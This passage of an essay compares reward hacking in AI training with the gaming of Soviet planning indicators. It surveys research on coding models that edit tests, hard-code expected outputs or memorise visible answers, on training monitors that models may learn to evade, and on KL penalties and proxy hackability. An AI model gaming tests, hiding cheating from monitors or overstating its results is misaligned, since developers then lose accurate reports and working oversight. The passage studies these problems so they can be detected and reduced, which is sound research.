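Selection inflates scores even when a model doesn't cheat. Cheating is harder to measure because a cheat and a real solution both pass the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) addressed this by changing the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one case, they changed the expected answer from 2 to 3. They told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model could therefore pass only by breaking these instructions.

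When researchers altered one test per task, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the impossible tasks that involved repairing real software, but only 2.9 per cent of those based on short programming puzzles. When they instead added a test that contradicted an existing one, it passed 54 per cent of the repair tasks. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognized a test and returned the result needed to pass.

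Small changes in the set-up greatly affected how often the models cheated. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under loose instructions and 1 per cent under the strictest. Letting it hand a faulty repair task to a human cut its rate from 54 to 9 per cent, but the same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered the models' scores on the ordinary versions of the tasks, presumably because they could no longer see why their code failed.

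METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found cheating on ordinary tasks that a model could have solved honestly. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one collection of tasks. On a second collection it cheated more than 43 times as often, including in every run of one task. There the model could read the whole scoring program, which may have given it the idea of cheating and made cheating easier. METR notes that the tasks in the second collection were also harder and used different software around the model, so access to the scoring program may not explain the whole difference.

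When METR told o3 not to cheat on one of these tasks, the instruction had almost no effect. In *ImpossibleBench*, strict wording worked very well for GPT-5 but less well for o3, which still cheated on 33 per cent of the puzzles. The effectiveness of instructions therefore probably varies too much by model and task for them to serve as the main protection.

These experiments tested finished models. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of how cheating can develop in training. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on coding tasks whose tests it could exploit. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to coding.

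Other researchers have since tried to prevent this in open models. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. For comparison, it trained another copy on a version with the loopholes closed. Before the coding problems, it trained some copies on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The researchers hoped that a model with this belief would cheat on tests without becoming worse in other ways, but the documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

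*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to have a principled character and then rewarded it on exploitable coding tasks. It tested the model on impossible tasks kept out of training and found that the character training had not prevented cheating. Together with *Shallow Beliefs*, this result is a reason to fix bad tests rather than rely on a model's values to make up for them.

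### When the features have to work together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examines large programs that coding agents built from scratch. Each of the 30 tasks has two sets of tests. The agents could see the tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features without adding requirements. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group the results, while a hidden test would do both.

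Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because the agent had written each feature separately and the parts could not share information. The gap between the two scores tended to be wider for longer programs. In the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only a fifth of the variation.

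One agent was asked to write a compiler (a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run). It produced a real one that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a fake that stored the answers to the visible tests, passing 97 per cent of those and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the version with the higher visible score, so it chose the fake. In the example of 20 equal models, selection only exaggerated the winner's quality, but here it discarded the better program.

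Zhao and colleagues also showed the agents tests that combined features. The gap shrank from 35 to 9 percentage points on the database task but grew by 25 on the compiler. Better visible tests seem to help when an agent can do the work but has no signal that it needs to, and to help much less when it can't do the work.

The gap persists in the strongest models of late 2026. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, allowing 4 to 18 hours for each. The models could test their work on some cases, and the researchers scored it on other, hidden cases. Scores on the hidden cases were an average of 18 points lower than on the visible ones, and the models overestimated their hidden scores by an average of 21 points. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with a hidden score of 54.6 per cent.

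Most of that gap cannot be cheating. Cole and colleagues audited all 2,912 attempts and gave deliberate cheats a score of zero, which changed only eight scores. An engineer who tests a design in mild weather may honestly fail to foresee what a storm will do to it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) makes the same distinction for short programs. A solution that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may just contain a mistake, so the researchers also looked for answers copied from the tests. *SpecBench* calls its whole gap a "reward hacking gap", which is too strong because the gap includes ordinary failures.

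Visible scores were still useful for choosing between attempts. Picking the best of eight attempts by hidden score would have raised the results of the seven strongest models by 14 to 18 points. Picking by visible score would have achieved about half of that gain.

### When the hidden test is wrong

Hidden tests miss some reward hacking and flag some honest solutions. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) held back 30 per cent of the tests for each programming problem, up to ten. Three programs by the coding agent Claude Code used a shortcut that was wrong in general but passed every visible and hidden test. A few honest solutions failed a single hidden test because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. An AI judge that read the code detected reward hacking better than the hidden tests did, and combining the two helped little, although the researchers had only 12 confirmed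 cases of misconduct on which to compare judges.

Tests can also leave out whole requirements. *SWE-Gate* (2026) supplemented ordinary tests of whether a repair worked with tests of further constraints. Of 644 repairs by four models that passed the ordinary tests, 221 (34 per cent) failed the additional ones. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6 and 18.8 per cent of programs that passed all the visible tests failed hidden tests of function and security, depending on how the model was given feedback. None of the feedback methods could correct a fault that no visible test had revealed.

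Some qualities are difficult to test. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed automatic scoring on 38 per cent of a small set of software tasks, and that this score overestimated its ability. Reviewers also looked for missing documentation and code that would be hard to maintain. In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 repairs written by AI. About half of those that passed the automatic tests would not have been good enough to accept, even after METR allowed for the maintainers' inconsistency. The maintainers had accepted only 68 per cent of a sample of human repairs that the projects had adopted. The AI models were from 2024 and 2025, and unlike human programmers they had no chance to respond to criticism.

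An overly strict test fails good work because it demands something the instructions never mentioned. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used two AI judges to find such tests and another model to loosen them. Of the repairs that had failed only these tests, 61 per cent passed the looser versions. But when the researchers made the model loosen tests that had seemed fair, 29 per cent of the failed repairs then passed, so loosening a test can easily let bad work through.

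A good public test can quickly stop being useful, as OpenAI's recommendations show. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks, partly because material from it was getting into training data (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*). It recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit found that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks were broken. Their tests were too strict or too weak, or their instructions left out requirements or misled the model.

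If 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, a model that passed 80.3 per cent of all tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those solutions were probably good, but it is impossible to tell how many from the score alone. Like Soviet planners, OpenAI replaced a measure that was no longer useful with one whose faults became clear later. But it found those faults within months, using AI agents to inspect the tests and five engineers to review each suspect task.

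### Hidden tests and state inspectors

Like the state inspectors who traced defects to their source, the Qwen Team checked how the model got its results. During training, a monitor read the record of what the model did, such as the files it opened and the web pages it visited. If the model found the original repair online instead of working out its own, the monitor reduced its reward. The team regularly reviewed new attempts and added any new shortcuts to the monitor's list.

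These are the average results on three sets of software repairs:

| Share of all attempts (%) | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut detected | 40.2 | 60.5 |
| Passed the tests using a shortcut | 28.6 | 0.6 |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8 | 61.1 |

A developer who looked only at the total would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. The improvement in the first row is large, but the team measured it with the same kind of monitor it had used in training. Fewer detections could mean that the model had stopped taking shortcuts or that it had learned to take ones the monitor missed. The fall in Soviet rejections in 1987 is ambiguous in the same way. METR warned in 2025 that penalizing detected cheating might teach models to hide it, and suggested using monitors to find loopholes in a test and then closing them. The Qwen Team does not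 expect any fixed reward to keep working as models improve.

A hidden test avoids several weaknesses of state acceptance. Nobody can bribe it, it has no output plan to meet at the end of March, and it applies the same standard in June as in January unless somebody changes it. But repeated submission can still get a poor model past the test, as it got the faulty scales past the inspector. If each poor version of a model has a 10 per cent chance of passing a noisy test, and the developer tries 20 of them with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 88 per cent.

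A developer with a release date to meet can still decide that a bad result does not matter or that the test was unfair. The claim of unfairness will often be reasonable, since 30 per cent of a leading test is broken, and some of the Soviet exemptions were reasonable too. The military agents worked for the buyer, whereas an AI developer usually runs the final check on its own product.

Chatbot Arena was an outside evaluator, but companies could still withhold unwelcome results from the public. Singh and colleagues recommended that the site permanently publish every score, including scores for private versions, and limit each company to a fixed number of versions at a time, such as three.

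## Penalties for moving away from the starting model

Developers cannot find every flaw in a test or a reward model, but they can limit how much training on a flawed reward changes a model. They usually use a KL penalty, which keeps the model being trained close to a reference model, normally the same model before reinforcement learning. The penalty works best when the starting model is reasonably good and rarely produces exploits.

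For one prompt, let π(*y*) be the probability that the policy gives response *y*, and π₀(*y*) the probability that the reference model gives it. The KL divergence is

KL = Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each one has become. A response that is now twice as likely contributes 0.69 each time the policy gives it, and one that is 100 times as likely contributes 4.6. Training then maximizes

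average reward − β × KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

### The best policy under a penalty

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximizes this objective. At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another cannot help, so a sliver must be worth the same wherever it goes. If *R*(*y*) is the reward, its worth is

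*R*(*y*) − β(log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + 1).

Setting this equal to the same constant for every response and solving gives

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The best policy therefore starts from the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Suppose the reference model gives an ordinary answer 70 per cent of the time, a poor answer 29 per cent and an exploit 1 per cent. The reward is 1 for the ordinary answer, 0 for the poor one and 5 for the exploit, though the exploit is really worth no more than the poor answer.

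| | Reference model | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer (%) | 70.0 | 73.7 | 51.7 | 2.3 |
| Poor answer (%) | 29.0 | 18.5 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Exploit (%) | 1.0 | 7.8 | 40.4 | 97.6 |
| Average reward | 0.75 | 1.13 | 2.54 | 4.90 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.11 | 1.23 | 4.38 |

As the penalty weakens, the average reward keeps rising, but the share of ordinary answers rises only slightly, to a peak of 74.2 per cent when β is about 2.5, and then collapses.

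An exploit that is rare in the reference model is easier to contain, but the benefit is limited. Making it ten times rarer has the same effect as lowering its reward by 2.3β. At β = 1, an exploit that starts at 0.1 per cent of responses instead of 1 per cent ends up at about 6 per cent instead of 40. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if the reference model never gives a response, the penalty keeps its probability at zero. But language models give almost any string of words some tiny probability, so this rarely helps in practice.

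With a pass-or-fail reward, a correct answer and a wrong answer that passes the test earn the same reward, so the formula increases their probabilities by the same factor. If the reference model gives four correct answers for every wrong one that passes, the best policy does too, whatever the value of β. The penalty therefore doesn't change the ratio of this kind of cheating to correct answers.

Real training can depart from the formula because all the prompts share the same model parameters. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model to multiply single digits, with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each of 64 problems. Before training, about 13 per cent of the answers that earned a reward were wrong. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training cut this share to 2.5 per cent, because the other problems taught the model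 to avoid that answer. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the share averaged 16 per cent after training, but individual runs ranged from 2 to 56 per cent. Larger training steps made cheating much more common.

### Penalties and early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of different strengths and compared their gold scores, which stood in for human judgment. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, which a developer could have reached by training without a penalty and stopping sooner.

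The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not change the gold score. This widened the gap between the two, and the researchers left the penalty out of their other experiments. They warned that the result might depend heavily on their training settings. By contrast, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence, although training may take longer to reach that divergence.

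Even if a penalty and early stopping give the same result, the penalty can be more convenient, because a run that settles down does not need someone to stop it at the right moment. But someone still has to choose β, and choosing it well takes the same information about real quality as choosing when to stop.

A safe divergence for one training method may not be safe for another. Best-of-*n* sampling has a KL divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of only 5.9. Reinforcement learning diverged far more for a similar improvement. Gao and colleagues also note that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially with little divergence.

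*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a bad proxy but does not improve the proxy. Developers can improve the proxy by collecting new human comparisons during training and retraining the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that dividing a run into *k* such rounds would raise the final gold score by an amount proportional to log *k*, so four rounds would bring twice the gain of two. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that each new reward model is as good near the current policy as the first one was near the starting model.

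### Rare answers with enormous rewards

The KL penalty can fail completely if a few responses earn enormous rewards by mistake. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed rewards, where the chance of a reward above *x* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. For such rewards, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model.

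Suppose the reference model's chance of earning a reward above *t* is 1/*t*³. A policy could behave as before 99 per cent of the time and give a response worth more than 1,000 points the other 1 per cent. This adds at least 10 points to the average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead gave a response worth more than a million points once in every 100,000 answers, the gain would be just as large, but the divergence would be only about 0.0003. Almost every answer is the same as before, so the policy is no more useful than the reference model, and the penalty barely offsets the gain in reward.

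With a light-tailed reward distribution, large gains in average reward require much more divergence from the starting model than with a heavy-tailed one. If rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 points requires a divergence of at least 50. Kwa and colleagues prove that optimization works well in the light-tailed case if some further conditions hold, chiefly that the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Under these conditions, if response quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

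The independence condition is hard to relax. Suppose the reward model is right on average at every level of quality, but makes large errors on middling responses and none on very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then go mostly to overrated middling responses. Selecting for ever higher scores brings the average quality back to where it started, even though all the errors are light-tailed.

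Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normal. Scores for random strings of tokens also seemed consistent with light tails, though the evidence for the larger model was less clear. The researchers then searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. The best one was a poor exploit, because using it in 1 per cent of answers would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points.

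Kwa and colleagues could not search every possible string, and both reward models are old and small by 2026 standards. Their results also don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, since light-tailed, independent errors should not produce one. They think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, so that the responses a reward model overrates most tend to be bad ones.

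Capping the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, and a pass-or-fail reward is already capped. But a cap can misrepresent what people want. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Other ways to measure distance

The KL penalty grows slowly as a response becomes more likely than it was under the starting model. A response that has become 100 times as likely contributes 4.6 each time the policy gives it, and one that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes only 6.9. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which averages the ratio π(*y*)/π₀(*y*) instead of its logarithm and subtracts 1. The two contributions are then 99 and 999. In the example with three answers, lowering β from 2 to 0.5 multiplies the KL divergence by 38 and the χ² divergence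 by almost 190.

Laidlaw and colleagues start from the idea that a proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under the starting policy's behaviour. If the correlation is *r*, and we measure both rewards in standard deviations under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)) / *r*.

Suppose the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations. If the χ² divergence from the starting model is 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.375. If the divergence is 4, the lower limit is −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen. The guarantee allows a larger divergence when the correlation is higher, but a developer has to know the correlation to use it.

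They also question whether the penalty should compare individual decisions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on saving insulin. A policy could give slightly less insulin each time, so each decision stayed close to the starting policy's while the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalized differences in how often the system reached each situation and what it did there. Without a penalty, the true reward fell from −72.6 to −599 (in thousands). It was −73.4 with a KL penalty on individual decisions and −47.6 with a χ² penalty on situations and decisions, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward.

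For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two comparisons are the same. In that experiment, the true reward was 16.37 for the starting model, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. The two penalties gave similar results, so the choice of divergence mattered much less than having a penalty. Both results use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer could not normally identify.

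The KL penalty also does little to stop a policy from losing variety. In the earlier example, a policy that gives only the ordinary answer has a divergence of just 0.36. *ARMOR* (2026) notes that policies can still collapse onto a few high-reward patterns under the penalty. Late in training, the reward can keep rising while accuracy on other problems falls.

For image generators, the best distance measure may be quite different. *UniGRPO* (2026) reports that an image generator trained without a penalty produced unnatural, oversaturated textures. A KL penalty strong enough to reduce the training reward considerably still left grid-like patterns. Penalizing squared differences between the trained and starting models' predictions during image generation gave realistic textures.

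### Why many recipes dropped the penalty

By 2025 many developers were training models to reason at length about mathematics and code, and some dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe, argues that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point, so penalizing that movement makes little sense. It also checks the final answer with a rule instead of using a learned reward model. A survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists several other recipes without the penalty, including Open-Reasoner-Zero and MiMo. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and also reported large improvements.

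The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares training with and without the penalty. After a first stage with β = 0.001, the developers continued training both ways. With the penalty, the policy moved back towards the reference model until the divergence was almost zero, and its results on competition mathematics hardly improved. The developers trained all their released models without the penalty.

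Dropping the penalty can make a model worse at tasks outside the subject being trained. *APO* (2025) found that a model that works with images and text learned to reason better and faster without the penalty, but did worse on general tests, apparently because it forgot things it knew. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) sets the penalty's strength by subject and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

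Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show why the kind of reward matters. They trained two small models on grade-school mathematics, using either a rule that checked the answer and its format or an AI judge that scored it. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model then solved:

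| Training method | Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's performance by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, it kept the larger model from collapsing. Although the judge had access to the correct answer, the smaller model learned to raise its scores by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up formatting tags.

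Gradient regularization, in the last row, steers training away from places where a small change in the model's parameters would change the reward sharply, rather than holding the policy near its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits are often narrow peaks of this kind, while good answers keep their reward when changed slightly. The method did best in all four columns, but they acknowledge that it could fail if the reward model overrates a broad range of similar answers.

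Training methods published in 2026 still differ in their use of the penalty. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trained agents to operate computer interfaces, where automatic checks can only partly verify an action. The training reward rose about equally with and without a penalty, but performance on separate tests declined without one. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), a medical model, leaves the penalty out of its main training. *Euston* (2026) rewards a model for correctly judging mathematical statements true or false and keeps a penalty with β = 0.001, which it describes as leaving the model substantial freedom, although the same value strongly held back Skywork's model.

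The value of β is a poor guide partly because recipes calculate the penalty differently. Developers estimate the divergence from samples because they can't add it up over every possible response. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that subtracting one common estimate from the reward made training collapse, while using the same estimate as a separate term in training was stable. Subtracting a simpler estimate from the reward worked better than either. An experiment in which the KL penalty fails may therefore have tested only one way of calculating it.

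### Last year's results and smaller bonuses

Like these penalties, the Soviet ratchet tied current behavior to a past baseline, because it set targets from last year's results. But the Soviet baseline rose with performance, which rewarded factories for holding back. In ordinary AI training the reference model stays fixed, so earning more reward at one step does not raise the baseline for the next.

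Some developers do move the reference. Ackermann and colleagues replaced it with the current policy at regular intervals, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of the policy as the reference. Replacing the reference loosens the constraint because the policy is no longer penalised for past movement. In theory, *i* rounds of training with a penalty of strength β lead to the same best policy as a single round at β/*i*. In the example with three answers and β = 2, the exploit's share would be 8 per cent after one round, 40 per cent after two and 98 per cent after four.

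Resets worked better in practice than this suggests. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, a gold reward model preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 78.1 per cent of the time with resets and 62.2 per cent with a fixed reference model. Weakening the penalty alone did not produce the same gain. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to training settling in flatter regions, which also happens with gradient regularization. Resets did not improve one of the four models they tried.

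The baselines also differ in that a Soviet target measured how much a factory produced, while the KL penalty measures how much a model's behaviour has changed from the starting model's, for better or worse. A steel mill under a similar rule would lose part of its bonus for switching to thinner sheet, even if its customers had asked for it.

Weaker bonuses are a closer match. Dividing the training objective by β gives

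average reward/β − KL,

so doubling β has the same effect on the best policy as halving every reward. A planner could do something similar by halving what a director earned for each extra ton. The director would still gain by making the sheet thicker, but would have less reason to abandon the mill's usual way of working.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, weak incentives are effective only if people do useful work without strong ones. The starting model in the example meets this condition because it already gives an ordinary answer 70 per cent of the time. Soviet producers may not have met it, so weaker bonuses might have reduced steel output as well as gaming.

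A penalized policy also responds more gradually than the building contractor in their model, who abandons all care when offered even a tiny bonus for speed. At β = 10, the exploit's share rises only from 1 to 1.5 per cent. Soviet bonuses were more abrupt because they had a threshold at 100 per cent of the plan, and halving the bonuses would not have removed it. The 1965 reform softened the drop by protecting part of the bonus fund when an enterprise missed its plan. But the reform changed the indicators and the bonus formula at the same time, so we cannot tell from its results whether softer bonuses reduced gaming.

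## Does the Soviet record predict that AI countermeasures will fail?

The Soviet history of replaced and corrected indicators might lead someone to expect AI developers to end up on the same treadmill. As an argument, the expectation runs like this:

1. Soviet planning and AI training both pursue a proxy.
2. Soviet countermeasures failed because producers adapted to each new measure.
3. AI training shares the causes of that failure.
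4. So countermeasures in AI training will fail too.

The answer depends on what counts as failure. If any continued gaming counts, most Soviet measures failed, and so have most of the AI measures researchers have tested. The more serious prediction is that gaming will keep undoing the gains, so developers will keep adding measures without getting models that do what people want.

Published work already makes parts of this comparison. Harrison applied Goodhart's law to Soviet statistics, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, cite the same law for AI. Their examples include universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and a program that steered a racing boat in circles to collect bonus points. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* compares an AI's increasingly sophisticated attempts to make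 its work look good to building a Potemkin village, a term that comes from the sham settlements Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great. These comparisons help explain how gaming arises, but they don't by themselves show that a remedy that failed in one system will fail in the other.

### When is a proxy safe to maximize?

Both systems clearly do pursue a proxy. This matters only if raising the proxy can make the real result worse, and Skalse and colleagues worked out when that is possible. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

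proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and true(π) > true(π′),

where each term is the policy's average reward. In other words, a change of policy could raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its total reward is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Values in the proxy | Hackable? |
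|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |

With the proxy in the second row, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth half as much. In the last row, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen, but the kitchen is worth more. So a proxy can safely leave something out only if the omission is small enough.

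Even the safe proxies in the table stop being safe if the robot can act at random. In the first row, a robot that cleans only the kitchen has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. A robot that cleans the attic half the time, and otherwise cleans nothing, averages 0.5 on both. Switching from the first behavior to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Among all policies that can randomize, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The proof is easiest when a policy can pick at random between other policies at the start and then keep its pick. Mixing the best and worst policies in different proportions gives every level of reward in between. Any other policy therefore earns the same true reward as one of these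 mixtures and the same proxy reward as one of them, though not necessarily the same one. If the two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them earns more than the policy on one reward and less on the other, so the proxy is hackable.

The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score almost as high as possible on the proxy. Limiting the choice to a finite list of policies does avoid it, because some useful unhackable proxy then always exists, provided that at least two of the policies behave differently. But training can continuously adjust the probabilities a language model assigns to its outputs, so a short list of fixed policies describes it poorly. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. The same reasoning suggests that Soviet planners could not have found a perfectly safe indicator either, unless it correctly ranked every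 way of running a factory.

The theorem shows that gaming is possible, not that it will happen. Its definition of hackability treats a trivial loss the same as a disaster and includes policies that training would never reach. For example, a policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing robot's proxy hackable, even though the robot is very unlikely to find that policy in training. Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier study of hand-made proxies in which optimization led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

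Laidlaw and colleagues use a less demanding standard, which counts optimizing a proxy as reward hacking only if it leaves the true reward lower than under the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the rewards its method repairs are not hackable in this sense. A proxy may therefore be good enough for a developer who wants a better model rather than a perfect one. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting the possible policies or the amount of optimization, as penalties and early stopping do.

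### Did factories defeat the planners?

Producers adapted to some Soviet measures. When planners fixed the value of old products, factories introduced overpriced new ones, and the Latvian works sent its rejected mopeds to the shops. But adaptation does not explain the whole record. The 1965 reform also suffered from rationing, fixed prices and ministries that still needed output, which would have caused trouble even if every director had followed the rules in good faith.

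Many measures also ended before anyone could see whether producers would have found ways around them. Hewett describes a typical reform as beginning with debate and a decree, followed by years of detailed regulations, before the authorities gradually reverse it, formally or in practice. Similarly, an AI developer who removed a penalty halfway through training would learn little about how well it worked.

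Hewett also describes Soviet planners as fairly skilled "firefighters". When it became clear in the mid-1970s that the oil industry would struggle to meet its targets, they left its management unchanged and diverted large amounts of equipment and other resources to it from the rest of the economy. He judges the results satisfactory, though expensive. Planners could evidently get what they wanted when they cared about one product, could measure it and were willing to divert resources to it, but crude oil is much easier to measure than the quality of a television.

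The Soviet economy also grew despite the gaming. Harrison calculates from Western estimates, which are lower than the official figures, that output per head rose by about half during Leonid Brezhnev's 18 years in power. It grew by 3.5 per cent a year until 1973 and by less than 1 per cent a year afterwards. Consumption per head rose by about 70 per cent over the whole period, again mostly in the first half.

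Enterprises gamed their indicators in both halves of the period, so gaming alone can't explain the slowdown. Managers may have become better at gaming with practice, which could help explain it, but the available cases don't include a measure of gaming over time that would test this.

### Which causes carry over?

Some causes of the Soviet failures have close counterparts in AI training, and others have none:

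| Soviet cause | Counterpart in AI training |
|---|---|
| Planners did not know everything an indicator left out | Developers have the same problem with rewards and tests |
| Managers knew the rules and had interests of their own | Uncertain, and perhaps different from model to model |
| Buyers could not refuse bad goods | Developers can reject outputs in training, but only if they can recognize bad ones |
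| Ministries needed their factories to report success | Developers need good results and often test their own models |
| Fixed prices and rationing distorted sales and profit | No close counterpart |

Unlike Gosplan, developers can also save a model before each stage of training, go back to the saved copy if something goes wrong, and change one part of the reward. Soviet planners could repeal a bonus rule, but managers would still remember what they had learned under it.

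Repeated runs can make some gaming predictable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers 318 runs of post-training, which turns a pretrained language model into a usable assistant. Before reinforcement learning began, the model's developers measured how common a behaviour was and how much more reward it earned than the alternatives, and they used both measurements to forecast how it would spread. They expressed how common it was as log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the behaviour's share of responses.

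Suppose an exploit's advantage raises its log-odds by 0.01 with each training batch. An exploit that starts at 1 per cent of responses will reach 50 per cent after about 460 batches, and one that starts at 0.1 per cent will take about 690. This example uses invented numbers, but it shows why making an exploit ten times rarer only delays it.

The developers fitted the learning rate in their equations on a single run. Across all 318 runs, the predicted gains in each part of the reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains. The equation for behaviours also predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards. Soviet specialists usually wrote memos about an indicator's faults after factories had worked under it for years.

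Forecasts of this kind cover only behaviours that somebody has thought to measure. An exploit that appears once in 100,000 responses has about a 10 per cent chance of showing up in a sample of 10,000, but training can make it common if it earns a high enough reward.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to remove what a model learns from cheating. An automated monitor flags attempts that look like cheats. Penalizing these attempts can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, so the researchers let the model learn from them only in a separate set of parameters, which they deleted after training. This could prevent reward hacks, including ones the monitor had not detected, and the model still learned the intended task. Soviet ministries had no equivalent method, since they could not delete a director's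 knowledge of how to hide capacity. However, the researchers tested theirs only on small models with simple monitors.

### Shaped by reward, or seeking it?

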